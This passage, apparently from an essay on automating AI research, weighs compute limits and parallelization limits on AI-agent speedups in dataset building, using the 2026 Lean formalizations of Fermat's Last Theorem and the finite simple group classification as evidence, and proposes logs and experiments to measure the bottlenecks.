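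Forethought gives seven replies to the compute view, ranked roughly by importance. The top one is that a company needs only one route to better AI, and some routes, such as improving the software around a model, may not depend on compute-heavy experiments. Another is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm reaches the same ability with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays the same because the largest runs grow as well. Forethought points out that the world's compute has grown more slowly than the largest training runs for a decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. It puts the chance of a large software intelligence explosion despite limited compute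 at 10% to 40%.

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that small experiments would be enough. In an article for Epoch AI, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances, and couldn't just scale up small versions. Magic similarly found that many improvements to tiny models fail on big ones. If recipes for datasets behave the same way, the corpus in the table would take more than a month instead of about a week.

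Generating data also uses chips that a company needs for other work. According to guesses reported by Transformer, it takes around 20% of AI companies' compute. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects the same share for the leading company in 2027, along with 35% for experiments and 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers themselves. At 20%, a company that stopped all other work could generate data only five times as fast. If it instead moved half of its experiment compute to generating data, it could generate data about 1.9 times as fast, but it could run fewer experiments to check whether the data was any good.

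Saving compute looks more promising than moving it around, because so much is spent on exploration. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about 10% went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Some of that spending was probably avoidable, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

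### Dividing the work among many AI workers

A labour speedup of 30 could come from one AI that thinks 30 times as fast, or from many AIs working at once. Many AIs help only if the work can be divided among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Most growth models leave out this duplication, and in them every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

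Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. These tools limit how many researchers can work usefully at once. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate.

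He gives two reasons why AI research can't be split perfectly into parallel work. A training run is a long series of steps, each needing the result of the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each one only up to a point. The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI copies can share code and logs instantly, which Trammell expects to give a large one-time gain, but they also tend to have the same biases, so a thousand copies writing a benchmark might all make the same mistake.

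The stages of dataset building differ a lot in how easily the work can be divided. Labelling images can be divided almost perfectly, but designing a rephrasing recipe can't, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time parallel agents saved on one well-defined job, writing a Lean proof of a theorem about finite groups from statements that were already correct. One agent working through the proof in order took 51.4 hours. Up to ten agents working at once took 12.3 hours, which was 4.2 times as fast, but they used 45.7% more tokens. The longest single piece took one agent 7.6 hours, so adding more agents could not have brought the total below that unless they split the piece.

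A 30-fold speedup just from adding more researchers would therefore be optimistic for this kind of work, unless the project is large enough to have hundreds of pieces ready to work on at any time.

### Eleven days and twenty-four days

Two projects from 2026 were that large. In August, Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2). According to Anthropic, dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally told them which parts to do first, but wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

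The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of every statement and the statements it depends on. There, an agent can prove a theorem from lemmas that nobody has proved yet, because Lean needs only the lemmas' exact statements. The agents could therefore work on the top, middle and bottom of a long argument at once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, and they finished it that evening.

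Dividing the work so finely also led to wasteful duplication, as Trammell would predict. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word. The duplication used extra tokens but added little time, which suits a company that has many chips and a deadline to meet.

Comparing the 11 days with the human effort exaggerates the speedup. A project at Imperial College London has funding to work on the same theorem from 2024 to 2029, but in that phase it aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, in a form that other mathematicians can reuse.

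In October the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project also had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems it found in the published arguments. People had a larger part here than in the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and reports that the agents started from a blueprint. Nie's team, led from Tsinghua University, had spent about seven months on part of the same classification.

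These projects are the best evidence that AI can do years of skilled labour in weeks. They are close to the ideal case for the formula, because almost all of the time was labour. Lean checked each proof automatically, and compiling the whole Fermat proof from scratch takes under six hours on 96 processor cores. Mathematicians had also published both proofs decades earlier, so the information already existed. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. A medical dataset has neither advantage, because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet and no program can work them out.

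Translation errors also do more harm in a benchmark than in a proof project, even when the dataset needs no new observations. A proof project only has to state its final theorem exactly right. If an agent mistranslates a lemma along the way, either the proof fails or the mistake turns out not to matter. In a benchmark, every question counts separately, so each mistranslation leaves a faulty question. Nie and colleagues tested the translation of ten definitions and theorems from textbooks and papers into Lean, and without a review only six came out right. That would be a good start for a proof project, but four faulty questions in ten would ruin a benchmark. Lean can't catch such errors, so the team also used a reviewing agent, which sent back 11 of the 14 sections in one book at least once.

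The coding tasks fall in between. A test can check a solution automatically, but someone has to check that the test is fair, so a laboratory could expect to write tasks at speeds like Axiom's but take much longer to learn which ones to keep.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a log of how an AI company spends its time building a dataset. For each step, the company would record when the step could have started, when it did start and when it ended, and whether any delay came from waiting for a person, for chips or for something in the outside world. Much of this is already in the company's job schedulers and message histories. Logs for 20 or 30 datasets would let a company replace the assumed shares in the table with measured ones, and see whether the shares for compute and waiting grow as agents take over the labour.

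Even the proof projects lack this record. When two parts of their library conflicted, Nie and colleagues had one agent fix the conflict while the others paused, and they can't say how much time the pauses took. They recommend logging each fix, including how long it held up other work.

Logs show where time went, but finding out what would have happened with more chips or more agents takes an experiment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. For data, a company could set several teams of agents the same task, such as improving a pretraining corpus in a week, and give some teams twice the chips and others twice the agents. If twice the agents helped about as much as twice the chips, compute would not yet be the limit. If only the chips helped,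 running more automated researchers would waste computing power.

Trammell suggests a similar test of how well research can be divided among agents. Larger and larger groups of agents would work for a fixed time on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, until the extra agents mostly repeated one another's work. The company could then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moved. Repeating the test on one task that a program can score and another that needs expert judgement would show how much of the speed seen in the Lean projects comes from automatic checking.

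Any such log should also continue after the dataset is released. A log of FrontierMath that ended at its first release would have missed the 16 months before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark.
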